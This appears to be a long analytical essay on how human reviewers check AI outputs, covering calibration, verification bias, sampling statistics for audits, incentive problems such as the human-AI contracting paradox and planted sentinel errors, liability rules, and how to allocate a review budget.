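Even calibrated confidence may not help a reviewer find errors. If the model that reports two separate kidneys for every patient gave each report a confidence of 99.8%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because it is right about that often. A reviewer would know how many reports were wrong but not which ones. Calibration means that outputs with the same stated confidence have the matching error rate as a group. Nearly every output can still be wrong for a smaller group within it, such as patients with unusual anatomy.

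### Where beliefs about AI errors come from

Without measured error rates, people have to guess where an AI will fail. They base the guess partly on their experience with other people, who usually fail at hard tasks before easy ones.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success on a problem was unrelated to how difficult the problem was for people, measured by the share who got it wrong.

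Other participants then predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve particular problems. Those predicting ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. This difficulty affected their predictions about half as strongly as it affected predictions about a person, although it should have had no effect.

They also judged ChatGPT's mistakes as they would a person's. They lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. This was a mistake, because failing an easy problem was no worse a sign for ChatGPT. The same inference is sensible for a student, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't solve equations.

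Experience only partly corrected these beliefs. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best strategy was therefore to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants still wanted the AI for both when the researchers had given it a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when they had presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

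GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the mismatch between what people and models find difficult isn't, as current models' mistakes in counting show.

People also respond more strongly to errors that seem strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. All of the answers were useless, but some were closer to the question than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install one nor advice on baby food helps, but the baby food answer seems much less reasonable. Parents who saw the less reasonable errors lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them asked for a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors.

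*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a more dangerous task. In the first of three experiments, 33 participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks, with those detected by a simulated AI highlighted in red. They then rated the AI from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see, such as someone partly hidden, and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight.

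Most of the fall in ratings came from missing anyone at all, so people don't simply excuse plausible errors. How hard the person was to see mattered less than where they were. When the AI missed hard-to-see people on the tracks close to the train, its average rating was 36.3, compared with 81.9 for people far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI couldn't judge danger, so the ratings partly measured how much harm a miss could do. It is reasonable to consider harm when deciding what to check, but misleading when estimating an error rate.

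Müller's participants saw the original images beside the highlighted ones, so they could notice every miss. A reviewer who approves a typical-looking output after a glance doesn't get this comparison, and errors they don't notice can't change their opinion of the AI. An error that looks ordinary at first may seem absurd once the reviewer has seen the scan, so finding just one could make someone who trusted the AI too much trust it too little.

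People's accounts of how they notice AI errors suggest that they often do so because the answer looks odd. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify false AI answers. Just over half of the comments described judging from the answer itself, and nearly half of those mentioned answers that were inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. Most of the other comments described checking against other sources or running the code, which can also expose errors that look normal. One student had received Arduino code that looked correct but failed when tested.

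### What ten clean checks show

Reviewers can check outputs instead of guessing how often they are wrong, but they learn little about the kinds they rarely check. In the example of 1,000 outputs, suppose a reviewer checks all 50 odd ones and ten of the 950 typical-looking ones. The reviewer finds 20 errors in the odd outputs and none in the ten typical-looking ones, and concludes that the batch contained about 20 errors and that checking the odd outputs found them all. The batch actually contained 58 errors, and the other 38 are in typical-looking outputs that the reviewer didn't check.

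If 4% of typical-looking outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 66% chance (0.96^10) of finding no errors, so this reviewer wasn't especially unlucky.

To work out which error rates ten clean checks can rule out, suppose that a fraction p of the outputs is wrong. The chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a rate as ruled out if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time:

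(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ten clean checks are therefore compatible with any error rate up to about 26%. At that rate, nearly 250 of the 950 typical-looking outputs would be wrong. A reviewer would need 74 clean checks to rule out a rate of 4%. The true rate in the example is 4%, so a reviewer who made 74 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error and would find about three on average.

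After ten clean checks, a rational reviewer wouldn't conclude that the error rate was zero. Someone who began with no idea of the rate and used Laplace's rule of succession would estimate it at 1 in 12. They would then expect about 78 errors among the 940 typical-looking outputs they hadn't checked, which is too many. If they knew how similar AI systems had performed, they could make a better estimate, but it would depend mostly on that knowledge and very little on the ten checks. This is a numerical version of Thomas Kelly's condition that the reviewer should stay unsure about whatever escaped scrutiny.

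The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check. If they catch only half, they will find errors in 2% of those outputs when the true error rate is 4%, and they will need 149 clean checks to rule out a 4% error rate.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this problem *partial verification bias*. It arises when they study how well a test detects a disease but give the definitive examination, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients who tested positive. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this makes the test seem to detect more of the disease than it does, because most of the cases it missed are never found.

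Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors screen 500 patients for cancer with a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

If you count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the other five cancers were found by biopsying only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the rate found in each group's biopsies to the whole group. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans (about 67) would have cancer, as would an eighth of the 400 with normal scans (50). By this estimate, the scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

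A reviewer who relies on oddness is using it as a test for errors. Checking an output then shows whether it is wrong, as a biopsy shows whether a patient has a disease. Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

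The correction works badly when few patients with a normal result have the definitive examination. In Cronin and Vickers's example, if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found no cancers instead of five, the estimated share of cancers that the scan detects would have risen from 57% to 100%. The estimate would have been 87% with one cancer and 77% with two. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive examination, mostly those with high test results. Its corrected estimate of the test's overall accuracy was about as precise as that of a study of 100 patients who all had the examination.

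The same correction can be applied to the reviewer's results, assuming that the typical-looking outputs were picked at random.

| Typical-looking outputs checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in all 950 | Estimated share of all errors that look odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 95 | 17% |
| 74 | 2 | 26 | 44% |
| 74 | 3 | 39 | 34% |
| 74 | 4 | 51 | 28% |

The true figures are 38 errors and 34%. With ten checks, the reviewer has about a 94% chance of finding either no errors or one, and both results give estimates far from the truth. With 74 checks, one error more or less still matters, but the estimates are close enough to be useful.

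The correction also assumes that only the test result affects which patients get the definitive examination. A reviewer breaks this assumption by choosing to check typical-looking outputs that seem slightly suspicious. If the reviewer's suspicions are better than chance, those outputs will have more errors than the rest, and the estimate will be too high. If the reviewer instead chooses short, simple outputs because they are quick to check, the estimate will probably be too low.

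### How a false belief can last

A reviewer who decides that typical-looking outputs aren't worth checking stops collecting the evidence that could show otherwise, so more experience may not correct a false belief about how often those outputs are wrong.

In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March called this kind of problem the *hot stove effect*, after the idea that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) illustrates it with a weekly lecture series. If the first lecture you attend happens to be dull, you may never return and so never discover that the series is usually good. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because if the first lecture is unusually good, you will keep going and soon learn what the series is usually like.

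Reviewers who stop checking typical-looking outputs also stop learning how often they are wrong. Suppose that 4% of these outputs are wrong and that many reviewers each check ten. Those who find no errors conclude that the rate is zero and stop, while those who find an error continue until they know the true rate. About 66% will stop, so the average belief will be about 1.3%, a third of the true figure, even though every reviewer's first ten checks were a fair sample.

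Rich and Gureckis tested a more complicated version on 101 people, who played beekeepers deciding whether to collect honey from hives. The cartoon bees differed in four features, such as stripes and wings. Only the quarter of varieties with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Collecting honey from friendly bees earned two cents, and a sting cost ten.

One group found out whether a hive's bees were dangerous only if they tried to collect its honey. The other group found out either way. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. People in the first group more often behaved as though one feature was enough to make a bee dangerous, so they avoided many friendly bees and never learned that they were friendly. The two groups still earned similar amounts on average, partly because a few people in the second group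 kept approaching dangerous hives.

A reviewer could make a similar mistake by relying on a single feature, such as whether an output looks odd. Suppose typical-looking drafts are reliable except for patients who have had surgery. A reviewer who has learned that odd drafts are often wrong and opens only those won't discover that surgery also affects reliability.

More experience may not help. In *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), people kept falling into this kind of trap even when the researchers tried measures they expected to prevent it.

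Seeing colleagues accept AI answers unchecked may make the problem worse. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who could do a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Verifying an answer showed them how good it was, while accepting it gave them a vaguer and more optimistic impression. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made the simulated people more willing to do the same, a measure of harmful reliance on the AI rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. Making verification visible instead reversed the effect. Biswas assumed both the optimistic impression and the social influence, so the simulation shows what would follow from them but isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way.

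### Code changes that nobody reversed

Organisations can make the same mistake when they judge lighter checking by the errors found later. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of code changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing about twice as many changes as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

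The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same, and so did the rate of later fixes.

The revert rate could stay the same even if the lighter review let more errors through, because developers revert a change only if it contains a problem, someone notices the problem, and undoing the change seems the best response. If 4% of changes contain an error and developers notice and revert half of those, 2% of all changes are reverted. The revert rate would still be 2% if the error rate doubled to 8% and developers noticed and reverted only a quarter of the errors.

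The steady rate is still some evidence. Some errors are hard to miss, such as one that crashes a product while customers are using it, and a large increase in those would probably have led to more reverts. AI reviewers may also have caught many of the errors that people used to catch. But the rate is much weaker evidence about errors that look like working code, such as a financial year that starts in the wrong month, because people may not notice them for a long time.

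Other figures from the company don't settle the question. The share of proposed changes that developers accepted hardly moved, but He and colleagues point out that this is a poor guide to quality once review has become more lenient or automated. They also estimated that AI use had increased the number of bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether the extra work fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

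Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports on code changes from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure for changes without detectable AI use was 46%, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of change, and greater trust in AI can't be the only reason.

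### Can a few random checks repair this?

Defenders of checking less can reasonably reply that a reviewer doesn't need to check most typical-looking outputs to learn how often they are wrong. The reviewer can estimate this with a *random audit*, which checks outputs chosen at random, regardless of how they look.

Rich and Gureckis's simulations of the beekeeping problem support this. Simulated learners who received feedback only on the options they chose became stuck with a false belief. Learners who received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected cases did not, so the selection of cases caused the problem rather than the amount of feedback.

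Random selection also meets the assumption behind Begg and Greenes's correction, since no hidden suspicion affects which outputs the reviewer checks. At the pace of the radiologists who reviewed AI drafts, 74 checks would take about 3.3 hours, compared with 44 hours for all 1,000 outputs. Reviewers can also spread the checks over several batches, as long as the AI system and the mix of cases stay much the same. How many checks are worthwhile depends on what the organisation would do differently if it knew how often typical outputs are wrong.

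An audit can measure only the errors its checks detect. If auditors reread a draft without opening the scan, they will miss the same prior-driven errors that ordinary review misses. Because errors in typical-looking outputs are uncommon, the low-prevalence effect could also make even a careful auditor overlook some of them.

Very rare errors are harder to measure. In the earlier example of 100,000 scans, the model missed nearly every horseshoe kidney, but this made only about 0.2% of its typical-looking reports wrong. To rule out an error rate that high, an auditor would have to check about 1,500 of these reports at random and find no errors. A hospital that already suspected the problem could learn much more from a few dozen scans of patients known to have the condition.

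## Whether checking that is rational for the reviewer is rational for the institution

A hospital can use an audit to learn how often typical-looking drafts are wrong, but the audit doesn't give radiologists a reason to act on the result. A reviewer with accurate beliefs, like the radiologist who is paid for each report she signs, may still check too little because others bear most of the loss from missed errors.

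### What a check is worth to each side

*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, models this conflict mathematically. A worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to an AI system. If she delegates, she chooses how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into verifying the result, and she redoes the task herself if she finds an error.

In the model's standard example, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so turning a failure into a success is worth 14 points to her. The same change is worth 26 points to the institution, which also bears only 30% of the burden of her effort. She succeeds at 75% of tasks when working by hand.

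Take a worker of medium efficiency (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), for whom doing a task by hand costs 2.5 points. Her reliability at verifying is 1, the highest in the example. An effort of s costs her s points and catches a fraction φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2s) of the AI's errors, so half of the full effort catches half of them and full effort catches two-thirds. If the AI is right with probability p, verifying gains the worker

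(1 − p) × (14 × 0.75 − 2.5) × φ(s) − s = 8(1 − p)φ(s) − s

The first bracket is the chance that there is an error to find. The second is what finding it is worth to her, given that her own attempt succeeds three times in four and costs 2.5 points. The institution gains

(1 − p) × (26 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 2.5) × φ(s) − 0.3s = 18.75(1 − p)φ(s) − 0.3s

More effort is worthwhile until the added benefit no longer exceeds the added burden. For the worker, this happens when (1 + 2s)² = 16(1 − p), and for the institution when (1 + 2s)² = 125(1 − p). If the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker's best effort is about 0.68. If it is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side of her equation is 0.8, but the left-hand side can't be less than 1. Even the first bit of effort is then more of a burden than a benefit to her, so she does best not to verify at all. At that accuracy, the institution would want an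 effort of 0.75.

| AI accuracy | Worker's best effort | Effort the institution wants | Final results wrong, worker's choice | Final results wrong, institution's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 19.8% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 0.39 | 1.00 | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 1.00 | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 0 | 0.75 | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 0 | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

As the AI's accuracy rises, the worker's checking effort falls smoothly, reaching zero at 93.75%. The institution would want some checking until accuracy reaches 99.2%. Between those figures, a worker who knows the AI's exact accuracy and responds sensibly to it does no checking, although the institution would benefit if she did.

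In the example of 1,000 outputs, typical-looking outputs fall in this range. They are right 96% of the time, so this worker would not verify them, while the institution would want her to put an effort of about 0.62 into each. Odd outputs are right 60% of the time, and she would put an effort of about 0.76 into each. Her behaviour would look just like the habit that critics call a bias.

The size of the gap depends on numbers that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi chose to make the effects visible. Less checking doesn't necessarily mean worse results, since the unchecked AI at 95% accuracy leaves far fewer errors than the checked one at 65%.

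### Which workers become less valuable

A worker who already delegates reduces her effort gradually, but a tiny change in her abilities can switch her between delegating nothing and delegating everything. This is because her payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, so it is best for her to delegate either all of them or none.

Two fast workers each have an efficiency of 0.8, and the AI they use is right 65% of the time. One has a verification reliability of 0.35 and the other 0.36. The first does best to work by hand and succeeds at 75% of tasks. The second does best to delegate everything and verify with an effort of 0.76, but she catches only about 35% of the AI's errors and succeeds at 74.3% of tasks. She accepts the lower success rate because delegating saves her work, but it makes her slightly less valuable to the institution than the worker who is slightly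 worse at verifying. When Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi added a cost that grew with the share of work delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work, and the switch from manual work to delegation became more gradual.

Workers who are poor at verifying can lose much more of their value. At an efficiency of 0.5, a worker whose reliability is below about 0.18 delegates everything and checks nothing, so her success rate falls from 75% to 65%. Her value to the institution falls from 6.75 points to 4.9. At the same efficiency, the value of a worker with a reliability of 1 rises from 6.75 to about 8.5, and the break-even reliability is about 0.37. Before AI, the institution had no reason to care how well these workers could verify.

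A better AI can also leave the institution worse off. A worker who is fast (efficiency 0.8) but poor at verifying (reliability 0.1) works by hand when the AI is right 65% of the time. When its accuracy rises to 70%, she hands everything over without checking. She gains 0.3 points, but the institution loses a full point because the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also fitted the model to one clinician in a set of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time per case. This is the kind of trade the model describes, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

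### The contracting paradox

An obvious remedy is to pay reviewers for finding errors. Suppose a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at $1 and always finds any error. If 1% of outputs are wrong, she has to make 100 checks, on average, to find an error, so the bonus for each one must reach about $100 before checking is worth the effort. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus must reach $1,000.

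Error rates near 1% do occur. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations in 1.47% of cases. That rate would require a bonus of about $68.

The bonus also has to be much larger for typical-looking outputs than for odd ones. In the example of 1,000 outputs, $2.50 is enough to make an odd output worth checking, but a typical-looking one requires $25. A hospital that paid $10 per caught error would get careful checks of every odd draft and none of the others.

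The hospital would pay a $100 bonus for only ten outputs in 1,000, and the $1,000 total equals what the checks cost the reviewer. Paying for correct results instead, as many employers do because they can't see who caught what, would be much more expensive. To make a check worthwhile, each correct output would have to earn the reviewer $100 more than a wrong one, and 990 of the 1,000 outputs are correct before anyone checks them. The hospital would therefore pay $99,000 to a reviewer who did nothing and $100,000 to one who checked everything.

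Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, the pay required for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may then reasonably delay adopting a better AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The initiative also notes that oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. Typical-looking errors are expensive to catch because their appearance doesn't help the reviewer find them.

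*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to a wide range of contracts. In its model, an employer can't observe a reviewer's effort and pays according to which final outputs are correct. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is now the AI's error rate. Cutting the AI's error rate to a tenth therefore raises that payment about tenfold.

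More elaborate schemes, such as a prize for reaching a target accuracy, might slow this growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that under any such scheme the required payment still rises without limit as errors become rarer. Their proof also covers random spot checks in which the employer pays for correct answers. The AI will have got most of the spot-checked outputs right, so a reviewer who did nothing would usually pass.

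### Paying for the effort itself

An employer who can see how carefully people check could reward the checking directly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi illustrate this with a reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort. This would raise the effort of the worker in the table from 0.68 to 0.82 when the AI is right 65% of the time, but her effort would stay at zero when the AI is right 95% of the time.

A larger reward would persuade her, but the institution might not want to pay it. To get an effort of 0.75 at 95% accuracy, it would have to pay about 0.87 points per unit of effort, or 0.65 in total, for checking that gains it only 0.34. The best reward for the institution to offer would be about 0.54 points per unit, at which she would make an effort of about 0.16 and catch a quarter of the errors. So the institution wanted an effort of 0.75 partly because the worker was bearing most of the burden.

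Effort is also hard to observe. A hospital can record how long a radiologist had a scan open, but not whether she was comparing it with the draft. If it paid her for that time, she could get paid just for leaving the scan open.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, identify another reason why careful work may become more expensive. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose careful work costs a worker 10 and always succeeds, while casual work costs 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the employer pays only for success, the wage must be at least 20 to make care worthwhile, because care costs 4 more and raises the chance of being paid by 20 percentage points. If AI lowers the costs to 9 and 3, the difference grows to 6 and the wage must rise to 30, even though both kinds of work have become easier.

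An employer may respond by redesigning the job around satisfactory rather than careful work. Fahn and colleagues show that this can be the most profitable choice even when careful work would create more value overall, and that both the firm and its workers sometimes end up worse off than before AI.

### Making someone liable

The law could instead make the person who relies on an AI pay for the harm its errors cause. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) call this rule operator liability and compare it with one that makes the AI's developer pay.

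In the model, an expert such as a surgeon or an architect chooses between a safe option and a risky one that might harm a client. An AI system advises her, but its advice is sometimes a hallucination, which is no better than a coin toss. She can check the advice, which lowers her own payoff and exposes some hallucinations but not all. In one numerical example, the risky option is worth 4 to her, but in 30% of cases it causes the client a harm of 20 and her a further reputational loss of 4. Checking lowers her payoff by 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.

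If the operator is liable, she checks the AI's advice to take the risk whenever its reliability (the chance that its advice isn't a hallucination) is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range she chooses the safe option, and above it she trusts the AI without checking. De Chiara and colleagues prove that her choices under operator liability are also best for society, because liability makes her bear the client's loss as well as her own.

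If the developer is liable, the reviewer never checks. She loses only some reputation if a bad outcome follows the AI's advice, so in this example she would take the risk even if she knew that the advice was a hallucination.

Operator liability gives the developer no reason to make the AI more accurate. Buyers can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so they won't pay more for it, and someone else pays when the AI is wrong. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only where it makes experts check. Once the technology is accurate enough, they favour making developers liable, because checking matters less and developers can still improve their systems.

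A compromise would make the expert liable unless she has checked the AI's advice. This can encourage the wrong kind of check if a court can confirm that she checked but not what she found. In the same numerical example, she would check at any reliability up to about 95%, beyond the point where checking is worthwhile. She would then take the risk whatever she found, so the check would protect her from a lawsuit but wouldn't protect the client. A radiologist would be doing something similar if she opened every scan so that the log recorded it, but didn't compare the scan with the draft.

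How well liability works also depends on how people respond to it. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a US appeal in which a filing cited court cases that didn't exist. The lawyer who filed it didn't catch them, and the trial court relied on them in an order that the appeal court later threw out. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, but that didn't ensure that this one checked the citations. Such cases don't show how many other lawyers checked because they feared the consequences.

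Liability may also fall on the hospital rather than on the radiologist who does the checking. Paying damages gives the hospital a strong reason to want careful checks, but the radiologist's incentives stay the same until the hospital changes them, so it still has to solve the problem of designing her pay.

### Planting known errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose making errors more common for the reviewer without making the AI worse. The employer deliberately puts errors into a small fraction of outputs, which Yin and colleagues call *sentinel tasks*, and pays a bonus whenever the reviewer corrects one of these errors. The reviewer doesn't know which outputs are sentinel tasks, so she has to check the others too.

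If the employer plants errors and pays reviewers a bonus for catching them, the reward for checking depends on how many errors it plants. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, a $20 bonus covers the cost of a $1 check even if the AI is almost never wrong. The employer knows the right answer to each planted case, so it doesn't have to work out whether a claimed catch is real.

More generally, if the employer plants errors in a fraction ρ of outputs and pays a bonus b, a reviewer who cares only about her average pay chooses her effort e so that

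ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises her chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that extra effort burdens her. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the equation, so her effort needn't fall as the AI improves.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of people labelling data for statistical estimates. It reached the same precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on a survey dataset and about 70% less on a protein dataset. The simulated people responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, except in one test where they responded more weakly, so these savings are not evidence of how real reviewers would behave.

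Planting errors has its own drawbacks. A reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs, including 50 planted errors, spends 5% of her time on work that helps nobody directly. A hospital would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error she missed from the reports before doctors saw them.

The most important limitation of planting errors in typical-looking outputs is that it rewards people for finding errors like the planted ones. Yin and colleagues show that the incentive to check an output depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be a planted case. Suppose a hospital adds 50 drafts with planted errors to the 950 typical-looking drafts and 50 odd-looking ones in the usual example. If all 50 planted drafts look typical, they make up 5% of the typical-looking drafts, and a $20 bonus makes it worth spending $1 to check each of those drafts. If only ten look typical, the bonus has to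 be $96. If none do, no bonus for planted errors will make typical-looking drafts worth checking, because a radiologist can earn every bonus by opening only the odd-looking ones.

Planted errors must therefore look typical too. In a radiology report, a planted error might describe two normal kidneys in a patient with one fused kidney, or change a nodule's width from 9 mm to 6 mm. Inserting an organ that doesn't exist would mostly reward reviewers for catching errors they would have noticed anyway.

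Yin and colleagues suggest planting real AI mistakes that people have already corrected, because reviewers can't tell these apart from the AI's ordinary output. But such a collection contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. If reviewers have been passing typical-looking outputs without checking them, the collection will contain too few typical-looking errors, and planting errors from it will reinforce that habit. A hospital could avoid this by taking its examples from a random audit, or from patients whose unusual anatomy it already knows about.

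The variety of planted errors also matters. The mixed-target search experiment showed that people who search for several kinds of target at once tend to miss the rarer kinds, so reviewers who keep seeing the same few planted errors may become worse at finding others.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can depend on the size of the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors that moved a rating by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four. Across all sizes they caught 44%, and they wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A manager who planted only four-point errors would therefore measure a catch rate nearly twice the rate for two-point errors.

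The same experts often recognised that the AI's rating was wrong without changing their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. An employer who wants better final results should therefore pay reviewers for correcting errors rather than for expressing doubts.

### When an institution should accept uncaught errors

A reviewer can serve the institution well even if she checks fewer outputs than she would need to catch the most errors. If a check costs $1 and 1% of outputs are wrong, checking everything costs $100 for each error found. If the average error does only $30 of damage, the institution should want her to skip those checks, and it would waste money by planting errors to get her to check more.

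De Chiara and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reliable AI. They find that even an expert who pays for all the harm stops checking when the AI is reliable enough, and they argue that decision makers should save the effort of monitoring as the technology improves. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that the best policy in their fact-checking experiment left cases to the AI when its calibrated confidence was high. These results go further than the rational inattention models, in which a single decision maker saves her own effort, because the institution and the people affected may also be better off.

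The argument is weaker when some errors do much more harm than others. An average cost of $30 could come from 99 errors that cost almost nothing and one missed tumour that costs about $3,000. If the institution can tell in advance which drafts might omit a tumour, those drafts are worth checking even though the average draft isn't.

It also matters whose losses the institution counts. Suppose each error costs patients $150 but costs the hospital only $30, because few patients discover the error and fewer sue. At an error rate of 1%, a $1 check prevents, on average, $1.50 of harm to patients and saves the hospital 30 cents. Skipping the check would therefore be in the hospital's own interest.

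## How to divide a review budget when plausibility and error rates diverge

An institution that has decided some checks are worth doing still has to choose which outputs to review. The value of a check depends on several things besides the chance of an error, so the best order for review can differ from both a ranking by how odd the outputs look and a ranking by how often they are wrong.

### Ranking checks by value per minute

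A reviewer can rank outputs by the loss that a check would prevent for each minute it takes:

priority = (chance of an error × chance the check finds it × chance nobody else would catch it × loss) / time

A reviewer who works down this list until time runs out prevents nearly as much loss as possible. The total can fall slightly short of the maximum because a long check near the end may not fit in the time left.

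In the example of 1,000 outputs, 40% of the 50 odd outputs and 4% of the 950 typical-looking ones are wrong. In the table, an error in an odd output is assigned a loss of 1, and a check is assumed to find any error in the output.

| Assumptions | Value of an odd check | Value of a typical check | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else is equal | 0.40 | 0.04 | Odd |
| Someone else would catch three-quarters of the odd errors, and a typical error costs five times as much | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 | Typical |
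| The same, but an odd check takes two minutes and a typical one takes ten | 0.10 / 2 = 0.05 per minute | 0.20 / 10 = 0.02 per minute | Odd |

With 100 checks and everything else equal, a reviewer who opens the 50 odd outputs and then 50 typical-looking ones catches about 22 errors, as before. Checking 100 outputs at random catches 5.8.

Under the second set of assumptions, the same plan prevents a loss of 15, but spending all 100 checks on typical-looking outputs prevents a loss of 20. These assumptions are plausible, since a surgeon would probably question a report of an organ that doesn't exist, whereas a missed tumour could go unnoticed for months.

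Typical-looking errors can also take longer to find, because the reviewer has to compare the whole draft with the scan rather than look at one strange sentence. With a budget of 500 minutes and the times in the last row, starting with the odd outputs prevents a loss of 13, while checking only typical-looking ones prevents a loss of 10.

An odd output is ten times as likely to be wrong as a typical-looking one, so reviewers should check the typical-looking one first only if the other differences favour it by more than ten to one. In the second row they favour it by 20 to one, because its errors are four times as likely to escape and do five times as much harm. In the last row the longer check reduces that to four to one, so the odd output comes first. Neither plausibility nor error rate alone can therefore determine the order.

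To use the formula, a hospital needs a rough figure for each term. It can estimate how often each group is wrong from a random audit, and how many errors a check finds by planting some. To estimate how many errors other people would catch, it could audit reports it released some months ago and see which errors someone had already corrected.

### Dividing time within a batch

So far we have assumed that each output gets either a full check or none. A reviewer can also spend longer on some outputs than on others, and usually finds more errors in the early minutes of a check than in the later ones. The reviewer should move time to wherever the next minute is worth most, until the last minute spent on an odd output is worth the same as the last minute spent on a typical-looking one.

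Suppose that t minutes of checking finds a fraction 1 − e^(−t/2) of errors, so that two minutes finds 63% of them. If the odd and typical-looking outputs differ only in their error rates, the last minutes are equally valuable when

0.40 × e^(−t_odd/2) = 0.04 × e^(−t_typical/2), so t_odd − t_typical = 2 × ln(10) ≈ 4.6 minutes

A reviewer with less than about 230 minutes for the batch should spend all of it on the 50 odd outputs. With 1,000 minutes, the reviewer should spend about 5.4 minutes on each odd output and about 46 seconds on each typical-looking one. This catches about 31 errors, compared with 23 if every output gets one minute. The typical-looking outputs still take 73% of the reviewer's time because there are so many of them.

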